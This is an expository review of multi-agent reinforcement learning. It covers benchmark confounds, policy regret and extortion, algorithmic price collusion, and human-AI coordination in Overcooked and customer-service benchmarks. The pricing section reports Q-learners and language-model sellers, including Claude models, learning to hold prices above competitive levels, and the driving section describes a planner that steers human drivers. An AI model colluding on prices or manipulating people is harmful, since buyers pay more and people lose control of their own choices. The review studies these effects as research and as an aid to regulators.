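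The scores in this test barely reflect how well the agents coordinate. Cardei and colleagues compared 276 pairs of results and found 121 in which the returns differed by no more than 1%. In 38 of those, one team lost at least twice as many turns to conflicts as the other. They then retrained three algorithms with a penalty for choosing the same task. Conflicts fell by 4% to 22%, but the return from the task itself changed by less than 0.4%. A benchmark like this can show that a team gets the job done, but it provides little evidence about whether sharing information during training improves coordination.

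### What else can decide the winner

Cardei and colleagues also ran the warehouse task with four robots in a larger layout, named "small". Independent PPO made 2.7 deliveries per episode and MAPPO made 0.12. Papoudakis and colleagues had found the opposite order in that layout, with returns of 19.8 for independent PPO and 27.0 for MAPPO. Both studies trained for 40 million steps. In Cardei and colleagues' 2026 runs, MAPPO's robots rarely got in each other's way, but only because they did so little. A reversal this large is more likely to come from the settings than from the value of a central critic.

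*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Complex Fully Cooperative Tasks* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) shows how much results can vary among methods that all share information during training. It compares eleven algorithms, but none is an independent learner, so the results can't show whether sharing information helps. In one kitchen of Overcooked, a game about cooking soup together, MAPPO scored 0.3, while MAA2C, a simpler relative with the same kind of central critic, scored 488. In a cooperative version of Pong, QMIX scored about 200, MAPPO 13 and MAA2C slightly below zero. Papadopoulos and colleagues did little tuning and mostly kept default or previously published settings, so better tuning might fix some of these failures.

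Papadopoulos and colleagues mainly criticize the tests. StarCraft teams fight scripted opponents, so part of their score reflects skill at surviving attacks. Papadopoulos and colleagues chose tasks with no opponents, where agents have to explore together and time their actions. Several methods that had done very well in StarCraft or simulated football did worse on these tasks than older, standard methods. On the hardest tasks, the algorithms could not be told apart by their scores at all. In a kitchen built around a ring-shaped corridor, no algorithm scored above 0.13.

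Weight sharing is another confound in nearly all of these studies. A team of four that shares one network trains it on four times as much data. Papoudakis and colleagues ran every algorithm with and without sharing. Sharing raised the average return in every environment except the matrix games, apparently most where rewards were rare, although the averages were too noisy to be conclusive. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* counts independent PPO with shared weights as a CTDE method. On that view, the StarCraft comparisons test whether a central critic adds anything to training that is already centralized through weight sharing, and they provide little evidence about agents that have to learn separately.

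One could try to avoid these complications by dropping neural networks. Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, with two predators chasing two prey on a grid. Independent learners each kept a table of their own five actions. Central learners kept one table per team with all 25 joint actions, and each agent chose its move by averaging over what its partner might do. Central predators took up to 18 steps longer to capture prey, and central prey were caught up to 24 steps sooner.

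In a variant, both predators instead took the joint action with the highest value in the table. This cut the capture time from 40.8 steps to 23.7 on a 5-by-5 grid with fast prey and unlimited stamina, but made the predators 6% to 15% slower on an 8-by-8 grid. Acting on a joint table presumably helps only if the team has tried the actions in it, and in at least 80% of the situations it met on the larger grid, the team had never tried the joint action that the table rated highest.

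The default rule for breaking ties between actions also affected the results. Untried actions often tie for the highest value, and in the usual code an independent learner takes the first one listed, while a central learner picks one at random. On the larger grid, with all agents equally fast, independent teams playing each other finished 5.5 steps sooner than central teams. When both kinds of team broke ties at random, central teams finished 5.6 steps sooner. That difference came mostly from central prey being easier to catch, so it was hardly a success for central learning.

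In this predator task, one predator can make a capture alone, so the predators never have to coordinate. Many cooperative benchmarks share this limitation. The researchers built a version that requires two predators per capture but did not run it.

### A test that could settle it

A better experiment would vary how much coordination a task requires while keeping everything else the same. Level-based foraging suits this well because the designer can set how many agents must load an item at the same step, how far each agent can see, and a penalty for trying to load alone.

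In each setting, the designer would train four versions of PPO, combining a central or local critic with shared or separate weights. All four would have memory and equal tuning budgets, and the designer would tune them on tasks not used in the final comparison. The designer should also include a lenient or hysteretic learner. The experiment should record the return, failed loads, and how much a team loses when a random partner replaces one of its members. Atif and colleagues also recommend comparing trained agents with random ones and measuring how many of the possible situations and joint actions the agents have tried.

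If a central critic helps by supplying missing information, its advantage should grow as agents see less of the grid and be close to zero when they all see the whole grid. If relative overgeneralization is the main obstacle, the central and local critics should both fail as the penalty rises, and only the optimistic learners should keep loading food. If most of the benefit of central training comes from pooled experience, the performance gap between shared and separate weights should be larger than the gap between the central and local critics.

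## What do independent learners settle on when their interests conflict?

Agents with conflicting interests have no shared reward that measures how well they have done, as agents in a cooperative task do. Two independent learners may settle on mutual defection, even though each would earn more if both cooperated. They may also settle on an outcome that benefits them at others' expense, as when two competing shops both charge high prices.

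### Regret when the partner reacts

Ordinary regret takes the partner's past moves as given. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, objected that this compares the agent with an impossible alternative, in which the partner reacts to the agent's actual moves while the agent secretly makes different ones. They proposed policy regret, which lets the partner react to the alternative moves too. Let uₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be the agent's reward in round t after it has taken actions x₁ to xₜ, including any effect of those actions on the partner. Then:

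- ordinary regret = max over y of Σ uₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y) − Σ uₜ(x₁, …, xₜ)
- policy regret = max over y of Σ uₜ(y, …, y) − Σ uₜ(x₁, …, xₜ)

The table shows both applied to 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, with the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs as before (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, if only one player defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator).

| Agent's behavior | Total earned | Best fixed action against the partner's recorded moves | Best fixed action if the partner reacts | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
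| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always defect | 104 | 104 (defect) | 300 (cooperate) | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 500 (defect) | 300 (cooperate) | 200 | 0 |

The constant defector has no ordinary regret, but it earns about 1 point a round when constant cooperation would have earned 3. No behavior here keeps both ordinary regret and this shortfall low. Each time the agent cooperates, its ordinary regret rises by 1 or 2 points because defecting would have earned more in that round, so it can keep ordinary regret low only by almost never cooperating. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues proved in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) that this kind of conflict can arise even when the other side remembers only the agent's last few actions.

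An independent learner can still achieve low policy regret if its partner has a short memory. The 2012 paper's method takes any ordinary no-regret algorithm, makes it repeat each action for a block of rounds longer than the partner's memory, and gives it only the block's average reward. With ten-round blocks against tit-for-tat, cooperating averages 3, or 2.7 if the agent defected in the previous block. Defecting averages 1, or 1.4 after a block of cooperation. The algorithm therefore learns that cooperating earns more reward, without any model of the partner. It learns more slowly, however, because the bound on total regret grows as T^(2/3) over T rounds instead of T^(1/2).

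No method can guarantee low policy regret against a partner with unlimited memory. Such a partner might punish the agent forever for its first move, and the agent cannot know in advance which first move is safe.

The definition above also compares the agent only with fixed actions. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) extends it to strategies that react to the history of play and change over time. Two players who both use tit-for-tat have low regret by this measure, although their ordinary regret keeps growing. The paper also proves that low regret of this kind requires limits on how strongly the strategies depend on memory.

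A pair of agents can have low policy regret and still do badly. The 2018 paper showed that when both players use common no-regret algorithms, they also have low policy regret, at least when the comparison changes only the agent's last few moves. These algorithms adjust so slowly that a few rounds of cooperation would hardly change the partner's behavior. In the prisoner's dilemma, two such learners end up defecting, yet both have low policy regret because neither could have quickly persuaded the other to cooperate.

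### Cooperation between agents that adapt

Weis and colleagues trained agents on the prisoner's dilemma and found that they learned to cooperate with one another only when they also faced random fixed policies in training. Even then, the agents defected if the researchers told them at the start of each episode which kind of partner they had and, if it was a fixed policy, exactly what that policy was. Cooperation therefore also required the agents to work out from play whom they were facing. An agent that does this adapts during the episode, so its partner can influence what it does next.

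Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation through extortion, the one-sided kind of policy that M-FOS came close to using against naive learners. Press and Dyson described it in 2012. With the payoffs used here, one extortionate policy cooperates with these probabilities:

- 11/13 after mutual cooperation
- 1/2 if it cooperated and the other player defected
- 7/26 if it defected and the other player cooperated
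- 0 after mutual defection.

A player who always defects against this policy ends up earning 1 a round. A player who always cooperates earns 1.91, while the extortioner earns 3.73. An adaptive player will therefore learn to cooperate, even though the extortioner benefits more.

The researchers tested this explanation in stages. They froze the network of an agent that had learned to adapt by playing only against fixed policies. A new agent that trained only against this frozen one learned to extort it. They then took two agents that began with extortionate policies and trained them against each other. Both became more cooperative, within each episode and over the course of training.

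The policy above suggests why. Two copies of it soon fall into mutual defection and never cooperate again, so they earn 1 each. Either could earn more by cooperating more often, so training pushes both toward cooperation. In the full experiment, the fixed opponents keep the agents adaptive, so each learner has an opportunity to extort the others. Their attempts lead them away from defection.

The staged experiments support this account better than the final cooperation alone would. But they cover one two-player game and small networks, and the result depends on the designer's choice of training partners. The adaptability that made cooperation possible also lets a partner that does not adapt extort the agent.

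### Learning to charge high prices

Competing sellers face a similar dilemma. When prices are high, each can gain by undercutting the other, but both earn more if neither does. Here, though, cooperation between the sellers harms buyers, who pay higher prices.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had Q-learners set prices in a simulated market. In the main version, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. The cheaper product attracts more buyers but not all of them, and some people buy nothing. Each period, the firms simultaneously set their prices, each choosing from 15 options. The state consists of the two prices from the previous period, so each learner has 225 states and 3,375 Q-values. Each learner treats its rival's last price like any other part of its environment.

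The competitive price in this market is about 1.47, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single round. The monopoly price, which maximizes the firms' joint profit, is about 1.93. Calvano and colleagues measured collusion by the profit gain

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

where π is the average profit per firm after learning, πᴺ the profit at the competitive price and πᴹ the profit at the monopoly price. A firm earns about 0.22 per period in the competitive case and 0.34 in the monopoly case, so a Δ of 85% means a profit of about 0.32.

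Across a wide range of learning rates and exploration schedules, Δ was between 70% and 90%. With one representative set of parameters, it was 85% for two firms, 64% for three and 56% for four. Learners that had no memory of past prices or gave little weight to future profit charged close to the competitive price. Calvano and colleagues inferred that the other learners had learned behavior that depends on reacting to a rival and valuing future profit.

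After learning had finished, the researchers forced one firm to cut its price for a single period. The other firm then cut its price too, and both gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, the other firm cut its price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the original cut. The firm that cut first lost 3% to 4% of its discounted profit on average, and more than 95% of such cuts were unprofitable.

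Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as punishment. They argued against the alternative explanation that prices were simply drifting back to a resting point, because a small forced cut led both firms to lower their prices further before prices recovered.

### Punishment or habit?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso dispute this interpretation in an October 2026 audit, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same market, then froze their policies. They confirmed the high prices and the response to a price cut, and found that a one-period cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But when they forced one firm to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other usually responded with the same kind of price war.

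This does not rule out punishment, since a rule could penalize any departure from the usual price. The audit's other tests are harder to reconcile with punishment. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, the two frozen policies led back to the same price or cycle of prices from all 225 states, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. Because prices can return by any route under a lookup table, a further drop before the recovery is weak evidence of punishment. Pairs of random Q-tables also returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, though they took almost three times as long.

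The most direct test of deterrence is whether a firm can profit from its best possible deviation. Once the rival's policy is frozen, it really is part of a stationary environment, so the researchers could compute an exact best response. Playing that response raised the deviating firm's discounted profit by an average of 17.5%. A firm that cuts its price once and then resumes its old policy loses money, but a firm that also plans all its later prices can gain. The learners never found these profitable deviations because they had stopped exploring.

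These numbers are hard to reconcile with the original study, which reported that in about half of the sessions both firms played a best response in the states they reached. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found only one such pair. They think the earlier check considered only single departures from the usual policy, but Calvano and colleagues say they compared each firm's learned policy with its best response to the rival's learned policy. Differences in training explain part of the gap. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs until their policies had stabilized, as in the original study, the average gain from the best deviation fell to 10.4%.

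In both studies, the coordination was specific to a particular pair of learners. When Calvano and colleagues matched learners with new rivals, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time. In the audit, the policies stayed frozen after rematching, and prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Rematching may therefore disrupt high prices only temporarily if the software keeps learning.

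It is also unclear whether competing firms would choose software that behaves this way. Calvano and colleagues usually gave both learners the same settings and judged them by their profits after learning. In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025), Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues also counted profits during learning and let each designer choose a learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor. They simulated all one million combinations of settings. When each designer's choice was the best reply to the other's, prices were only slightly above the competitive level. Much higher prices required the designers to choose their settings jointly. But price competition was stronger in their market than in Calvano and colleagues', because the cheaper seller got every customer.

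Results for one kind of software may not apply to another. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put small language models into a four-seller version of the market, told them to maximize long-run profit, and gave them a table of recent prices. When all four sellers used the same Claude model, they captured 79% of the possible gain from collusion, compared with 24% when all four used the same DeepSeek model. A market of GPT models captured none, because their prices rose above the monopoly level.

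### High prices from a missing variable

Sellers can also end up with high prices by leaving their rivals out of their demand models. Many firms estimate how their sales depend on their own price and then charge the price that looks most profitable. This estimate is wrong if a rival's price tends to change at the same time.

Suppose two sellers have no production costs, and each one's sales are

d = 2.5 − p + 0.4r

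where p is the seller's own price and r is its rival's. The competitive price is 1.56 and the monopoly price is 2.08. Now suppose both sellers charge 1.4 in some weeks and 1.6 in others, always changing together. Each sells 1.66 units at the lower price and 1.54 at the higher one. It concludes that raising its price by 0.2 costs it 0.12 units, but if the rival had kept its price fixed, the loss would have been 0.2.

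Each seller therefore fits the line d = 2.5 − 0.6p and calculates that 2.08 is the most profitable price. When both charge it, each sells 1.25 units, as its model predicted. They are charging the monopoly price, and nothing in their data indicates a mistake.

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Its size depends on how closely the two prices have moved together. The table assumes that both sellers' past prices averaged 1.5.

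| Average rise in the rival's price when the seller's own price rises by 1 | Demand the seller estimates | Price it chooses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.1 − p | 1.55 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 − 0.8p | 1.75 |
| 1 | 2.5 − 0.6p | 2.08 |

The prices don't have to move together at first. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studied sellers that begin with independent random prices. If both sellers in the example start with prices around 1, their first estimates lead both to charge about 1.45. Each seller's records now contain low prices from when its rival's price was low and higher prices from when its rival's price was higher. Baek and colleagues proved that this correlation persists and pushes final prices above the competitive level whenever the sellers start with similar enough prices on the same side of that level. With two sellers, this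 condition covers at least a quarter of all possible pairs of average starting prices.

In the extreme case, the sellers start with the same average price, vary it very little and keep learning indefinitely. Their prices reach the monopoly level if they started below the competitive level or above the monopoly level. Prices that started between the two levels stay where they were. Simulations based on the apartment rental market in Greater Boston also produced prices above the competitive level. These sellers consider only the next period's profit and cannot punish anyone.

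The result depends on the sellers ending their experiments. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026), the source of the demand figures in the example above, considers sellers who keep adding independent random changes to their prices. If these changes never shrink, they gradually remove the bias, and prices converge to the competitive level. If they shrink at a commonly recommended rate, the final prices depend on chance. In three simulated runs with identical settings, prices ended near the competitive level in one, near the monopoly level in another, and in between in the third.

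Wu and Zeevi also compared these sellers with ones that include rivals' prices in their demand model. The sellers that included rivals' prices earned more in mixed markets, and including them was the better choice whatever the other sellers did. So leaving out rivals' prices is a poor long-run plan for raising prices. It might still raise prices by accident, for instance if firms cannot observe rivals' prices or stop experimenting early because random price changes cost them revenue.

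### Gas stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from German gas stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The data did not show which stations used it, so *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) inferred adoption from sudden changes in the pricing patterns that such software tends to produce. Stations that adopt may also differ from others in ways that affect their margins. To reduce this problem, the study used adoption by a station's headquarters to predict whether the station itself adopted.

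Margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with local competitors. That makes it less likely that the software simply estimated demand better or lowered costs, since either should also have helped stations without competitors. In a 2020 version of the study, Assad and colleagues found that in areas with exactly two stations, average margins did not change when only one station adopted the software, and rose by 28% when both did.

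These data suggest that pricing software reduced competition, but they don't show whether the programs learned by trial and error or followed rules written by people, whether their demand models included rivals' prices, or whether undercutting was profitable. Higher margins when both stations adopt the software could result from the programs learning to punish undercutting, a pricing pattern they developed together, or correlated errors in their demand models.

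The two stations may also have bought their software from the same company. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov's (2023) summary of the study they coauthored, discusses the possibility that a shared supplier coordinates its customers' prices. In that case, the stations' programs might not be independent learners.

### Telling strategy from error

One could look for collusion by measuring regret. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews work that applies no-regret guarantees to regulating pricing algorithms. Measuring ordinary regret can show that prices are too high, but not why. In the two-seller example, a seller earns 2.60 when both charge the monopoly price of 2.08, but would earn 2.78 by charging 1.67 while its rival stayed at 2.08. The seller therefore has ordinary regret whether it keeps its price high because of a bad estimate or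 because it expects retaliation.

Policy regret separates these two cases, provided the comparison includes every pricing plan and not just fixed prices. If retaliation really does deter undercutting, no plan beats the current one once the rival's reactions count. If the high price is a mistake, some plan does. The 17.5% gain in the audit is a measurement of this kind. Combined with two other tests on frozen programs, it can distinguish three explanations for high prices:

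| Test, with learning switched off | Effective punishment | Habit of one pair | Rivals missing from the demand model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Force one seller to cut its price | Rival cuts its price | Rival cuts its price | Rival's price stays the same |
| Compute the best plan against the rival | No gain over current behavior | Gain | Gain |
| Replace the rival with a stranger | Still punishes undercutting | Coordination breaks down | Price stays the same |

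Another test would be to leave learning on and add independent random changes to each seller's prices. If a missing variable is causing the high prices, this should reduce the bias and bring prices down. Q-learners are less likely to respond this way, since Calvano and colleagues' learners explored at random for much of their training and still ended up with high prices.

These tests require access to the software. Calvano and colleagues suggest that regulators and courts could demand it from firms and run it in a simulation of the industry. The testers would need every competing seller's program, including any tables or estimates it had learned in the market, because a program tested against an unfamiliar one may no longer show the behavior that raised prices.

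## Do agents trained this way work well with people?

The tests for pricing software freeze each program and run it again. A designer cannot do that with a person, who reacts to an agent from the start and gets used to it over time. Robots and assistants still need to predict what people will do, and the easiest way is again to treat people as part of the environment's dynamics.

Designers who treat other agents as part of the environment can make two separate mistakes. They can predict people's movements as if the agent had no effect on them. They can also train the agent with a single partner, usually a copy of itself, so that it learns that partner's habits as if they were fixed features of the environment.

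### Robots that freeze

Nearly every robot built to move among people before 2010 used a predict-then-act design, according to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017). The robot forecasts where each pedestrian will walk, then looks for a path that avoids them all. When a crowd makes the surroundings complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. Trautman and Krause (2010) described this failure in *Unfreezing the Robot* and called it the freezing robot problem. A feasible path typically exists even when the robot freezes, according to Trautman's thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013).

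Better forecasts don't solve the problem. Trautman and Krause found that the predictions for individual pedestrians, and the uncertainty in them, contributed little to it. Suppose a robot 60 cm wide meets a row of people walking towards it with 50 cm gaps between them. A perfect forecast of where they would walk if the robot weren't there contains no gap wide enough. But if two neighbors each move 10 cm aside, as people in crowds do, the robot can get through with 5 cm to spare on each side.

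*Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015) argues that a robot can avoid freezing if it anticipates people's cooperation. Its method, interacting Gaussian processes, uses a probability model of people's paths that accounts for how they cooperate to avoid collisions.

A robot can treat pedestrians as part of the environment without freezing. The local transition function Tᵢ(s, aᵢ, s′) depends on the robot's own action, so it can reflect that people make room when the robot moves forward. A robot that learned by trial and error in real crowds could discover this without representing pedestrians as agents. Predict-then-act leaves out this response because it uses the same forecast of pedestrian movement for every action the robot might take.

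### Cars that plan for a driver's response

Planners for autonomous cars traditionally made the same mistake. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* describes treating other cars as moving obstacles as physically safe, but says that it makes a car's behavior defensive and opaque. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, instead put a model of the driver's response inside the car's own planning problem. Let x be the current state, u_R the car's planned sequence of actions and u_H the driver's. The car solves

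max over u_R of R_R(x, u_R, u_H\*(x, u_R))

where u_H\*(x, u_R) ≈ argmax over u_H of R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

The second line computes how the driver would respond to a given plan, using an estimate R_H of the driver's reward function. The first line selects the plan that is best for the car given that response. To estimate R_H, the researchers assume that drivers are "noisily optimal", meaning that the probability of a driver's actions is proportional to exp(R_H).

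Suppose the car is about to change lanes, and its reward for merging behind another driver is 2. Its reward for merging ahead is 5 if the driver brakes and −10 if the driver doesn't. Once the car starts to merge ahead, the driver's reward is −1 for braking and −10 for keeping speed. A planner that forecasts a constant speed for the driver will merge behind. The nested planner calculates that the driver will brake, so it merges ahead.

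The same optimization produced behavior that nobody had programmed as a signal. The car blocked two lanes to get a driver to move to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get a driver to go first. Sadigh and colleagues also ran a user study, which suggested that the car could change people's driving in the ways it planned.

This approach depends heavily on the driver model. In the lane example, merging ahead is the better choice only if the driver brakes more than 80% of the time, and a distracted driver may not. The inner problem also treats the driver as knowing the car's whole plan, when a real driver sees only its beginning. And it covers a driver's immediate response but not what drivers learn after meeting many such cars, which is the kind of change that LOLA tries to anticipate. (A system that can steer people's actions may also come to change their goals or feedback,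 which is a separate problem.)

### Learning a copy's habits

Self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself, has produced programs that beat experts at Go and other competitive games. Carroll, Shah and colleagues argued in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) that this success would not carry over to cooperation. In one of their competitive examples, the agent makes a move that guarantees it at least 3 points, and gets 7 when its human opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, the agent tries for a shared reward of 8 that depends on the person choosing correctly, but the person makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst possible outcome.

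They tested this with a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. The five kitchens call for different kinds of coordination:

- In Cramped Room, the players share a small space and easily collide.
- In Asymmetric Advantages, each player is better placed for some jobs than for others.
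- Coordination Ring has a circular path, so the players have to agree on a direction.
- In Forced Coordination, neither player can make and deliver a soup alone.
- In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter is faster than carrying them around it.

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen. They then used behavior cloning, which trains a network to predict what a person would do in a given state. They made this human model part of the game's dynamics and trained an agent with PPO, as they would for any single-agent problem. This agent was therefore an independent learner, and its problem was stationary because its partner's policy was fixed.

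Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one of three agents. One agent had trained through self-play and another through population-based training, in which agents train together and mutated copies of the best replace the worst. The third had trained with the human model. It earned more than the other two in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play and p < 0.01 against population-based training), and in some cases it also did better than pairs of people.

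The self-play agents had learned conventions that people didn't share. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while the person filled the other. In Coordination Ring, they usually played as if everyone would move in one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

Training with the human model helped less with real people than it had in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the self-play agents. In Cramped Room, for example, these agents always took the same route to deliver soup, even when someone was in the way, and people learned to stay clear of it. The human model never adapted in this way, so an agent trained with it could not learn to make use of a partner's ability to adapt. Using a fixed model of people was better than assuming that they are copies of the agent, but the model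 left out their ability to adapt, which affected the results.

Another possible explanation is that the human model, which behaved more randomly than a self-play partner, helped just by exposing the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but proposed training one agent on many kitchens to see whether self-play would then lead to more general ways of coordinating.

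### Varied partners in place of human data

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found that human models learned from a few recordings did not cover the full range of human behavior. It compared the models with real players on their share of the deliveries and of the onions placed in pots. Instead of using such models, it trains agents with partners that have different preferences. For example, one partner might gain 5 extra points for picking up an onion, while another loses 5.

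Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used no human data at all. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

1. Train several self-play agents separately, and save copies of each at different points in its training.
2. Train a new agent to work well with all of these saved copies, whose policies no longer change.

The separate training runs produce different conventions, and the early copies stand in for unskilled partners. If half the partners in Coordination Ring go clockwise and half go the other way, an agent that always chooses one direction fails half the time, so it has a reason to watch its partner first. (Partner variety had a similar effect on Weis and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma agents.) With human partners, Fictitious Co-Play scored significantly higher than self-play, population play and an agent trained with a human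 model, and people also preferred playing with it.

Separate training runs may still arrive at the same convention. CoMeDi, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), therefore looks for partners that do badly with one another, and includes a safeguard against partners that sabotage the game on purpose. In its user study, CoMeDi was the only method to beat the 3.25 average of people who played with an expert human, though the evidence is not strong (p = 0.045). *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a generative model that produces new partners, and can use a small amount of human data to make them more like people.

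*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jha and colleagues got self-play agents to work with unfamiliar human partners by training them on many kitchens, as Carroll and colleagues had proposed. But varied surroundings were not enough in Zhang and colleagues' foraging task, where two agents must meet at the same goal. Self-play agents trained with many goal locations still did worse with new partners. When both the partner and the locations were new, they earned about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners.

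Zhang and colleagues' own method, CECP, combines the two kinds of variety. The agent trains with six partners, each saved at three stages of skill, in randomly generated kitchens. It also learns to predict the next state of the game from its own action and a summary z of what it has observed so far, by minimizing

L = −log p(s′ | z, a)

The next state depends on what the partner does, so an agent can predict that state well only if z contains information about the partner. Like Weis and colleagues' agents, this agent treats the partner as part of the environment and infers from play what kind of partner it has.

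Seventy-three people played in two kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, with CECP and five other agents, including Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi. CECP earned the highest average return, even though it had never trained in either kitchen and the methods designed for a single kitchen had trained on the ones tested. People also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. Its internal state partly reflected how skilled its partner was. With a poorly trained partner, it put its onion where it would complete at least one soup instead of relying on the partner to fill the nearer pot.

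It is hard to tell how much of this came from the variety of partners. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the training partners behaved in the same situation. CECP's partners averaged 0.30 and CoMeDi's averaged 0.43, so the most varied partners didn't produce the best agent. CECP differed from the self-play agent trained on many kitchens in both its varied partners and its prediction task, and the study with people didn't test these separately.

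### When the other player is a customer

Language-model agents deal with people mostly through conversation. In the customer service benchmark τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer, who supplies information while the agent makes all the changes. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a telecom setting in which the customer acts too. If a phone has no mobile data, for instance, the agent can turn on roaming in the company's records, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode. Barres and colleagues model this as a Dec-POMDP because neither side sees the whole state and both work towards the same outcome.

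To measure how much working through another person lowers performance, they also ran the tasks with the agent controlling everything, including the phone. When the agent had to guide a simulated user instead, the success rate fell by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini. Part of the drop may come from missing information, because the agent working alone also received a written summary of the problem. When guiding the user, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecom tasks, o4-mini 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%.

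Those results are out of date. The three best models now score 99.1%, 99.1% and 98.8% on Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, so having to guide the simulated user can lower their scores by no more than about one percentage point. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has also corrected some of the tasks since 2025, which may explain part of the rise.

But these scores depend on who plays the user. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and tried seven language models as the customer.

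| Tasks | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telecom | 83% | 97% |
| Airline | 64% | 92% |
| Retail | 59% | 89% |
| Banking | 41% | 46% |

Each task ran only once with each simulated customer, so some of this variation is chance. The banking tasks, which require the agent to search a large collection of documents, were hard whichever model played the customer, so the choice of customer model is probably not the main difficulty there. The simulated customers' most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it, as when one opened the conversation with its name and phone number. Such early disclosures hardly changed the success rate, but they spared the agent some of the work that the benchmark was supposed to test.

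People are harder to help than simulated customers. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in the original τ-bench. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. People wrote short messages more often (29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o as a simulated customer), and they were less polite and more likely to blame the agent.

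Participants also often disagreed with the benchmark's automatic scoring. They considered 71% of the conversations scored as failures to be successful, and a third of those scored as successes to be failures or only partly successful. A lower score with people therefore doesn't necessarily mean fewer satisfied customers.

Agents can also work better with some people than with others. In Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues' *Lost in Simulation* (2026), an agent running on GPT-4o succeeded in 50.6% of retail tasks with American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Results with simulated users were also a less accurate guide to results with AAVE speakers. An agent tuned to one simulated customer may therefore adapt to that simulator's behavior, much as self-play agents adapt to the behavior of their copies.

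Both studies with people used the original τ-bench, where the customer only talks, so they do not show how well current agents can guide a real person through a phone's settings.

### What a decisive study would need

Most Overcooked studies have tested brief encounters. Zhang and colleagues' participants played one 200-step game with each agent. The 40 participants in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) played six rounds, each with a different agent. *CooT* (2025) came closer to testing a working relationship. It introduced an agent that adapts using earlier games, and its 36 participants played eight games in a row with each agent, though each set of eight took only about five minutes.

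The results could change if partners play together for longer. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved from one game to the next as they worked out a shared strategy, while the performance of people paired with an AI stayed about the same. A comparison based on the first game would underestimate what two people can achieve together. People with an AI partner also tended to deliver the dishes and leave the onions to the AI. This had no visible effect on the score, so a study that recorded only scores would miss this division of work.

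A better study would have the same people return for many sessions, in kitchens where neither player can do well alone. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) chose its kitchens for this reason, and included teams of three as well as pairs. Each person would work with one of four partners:

- an agent trained with a fixed human model
- an agent trained with varied partners, with memory only of the current game
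- an agent that also keeps learning from its games with that person
- another person.

If a fixed model of people is good enough, the first agent should perform as well as the others throughout the sessions. If adaptation on both sides matters, the agent that keeps learning and the pairs of people should come to outperform the first agent.

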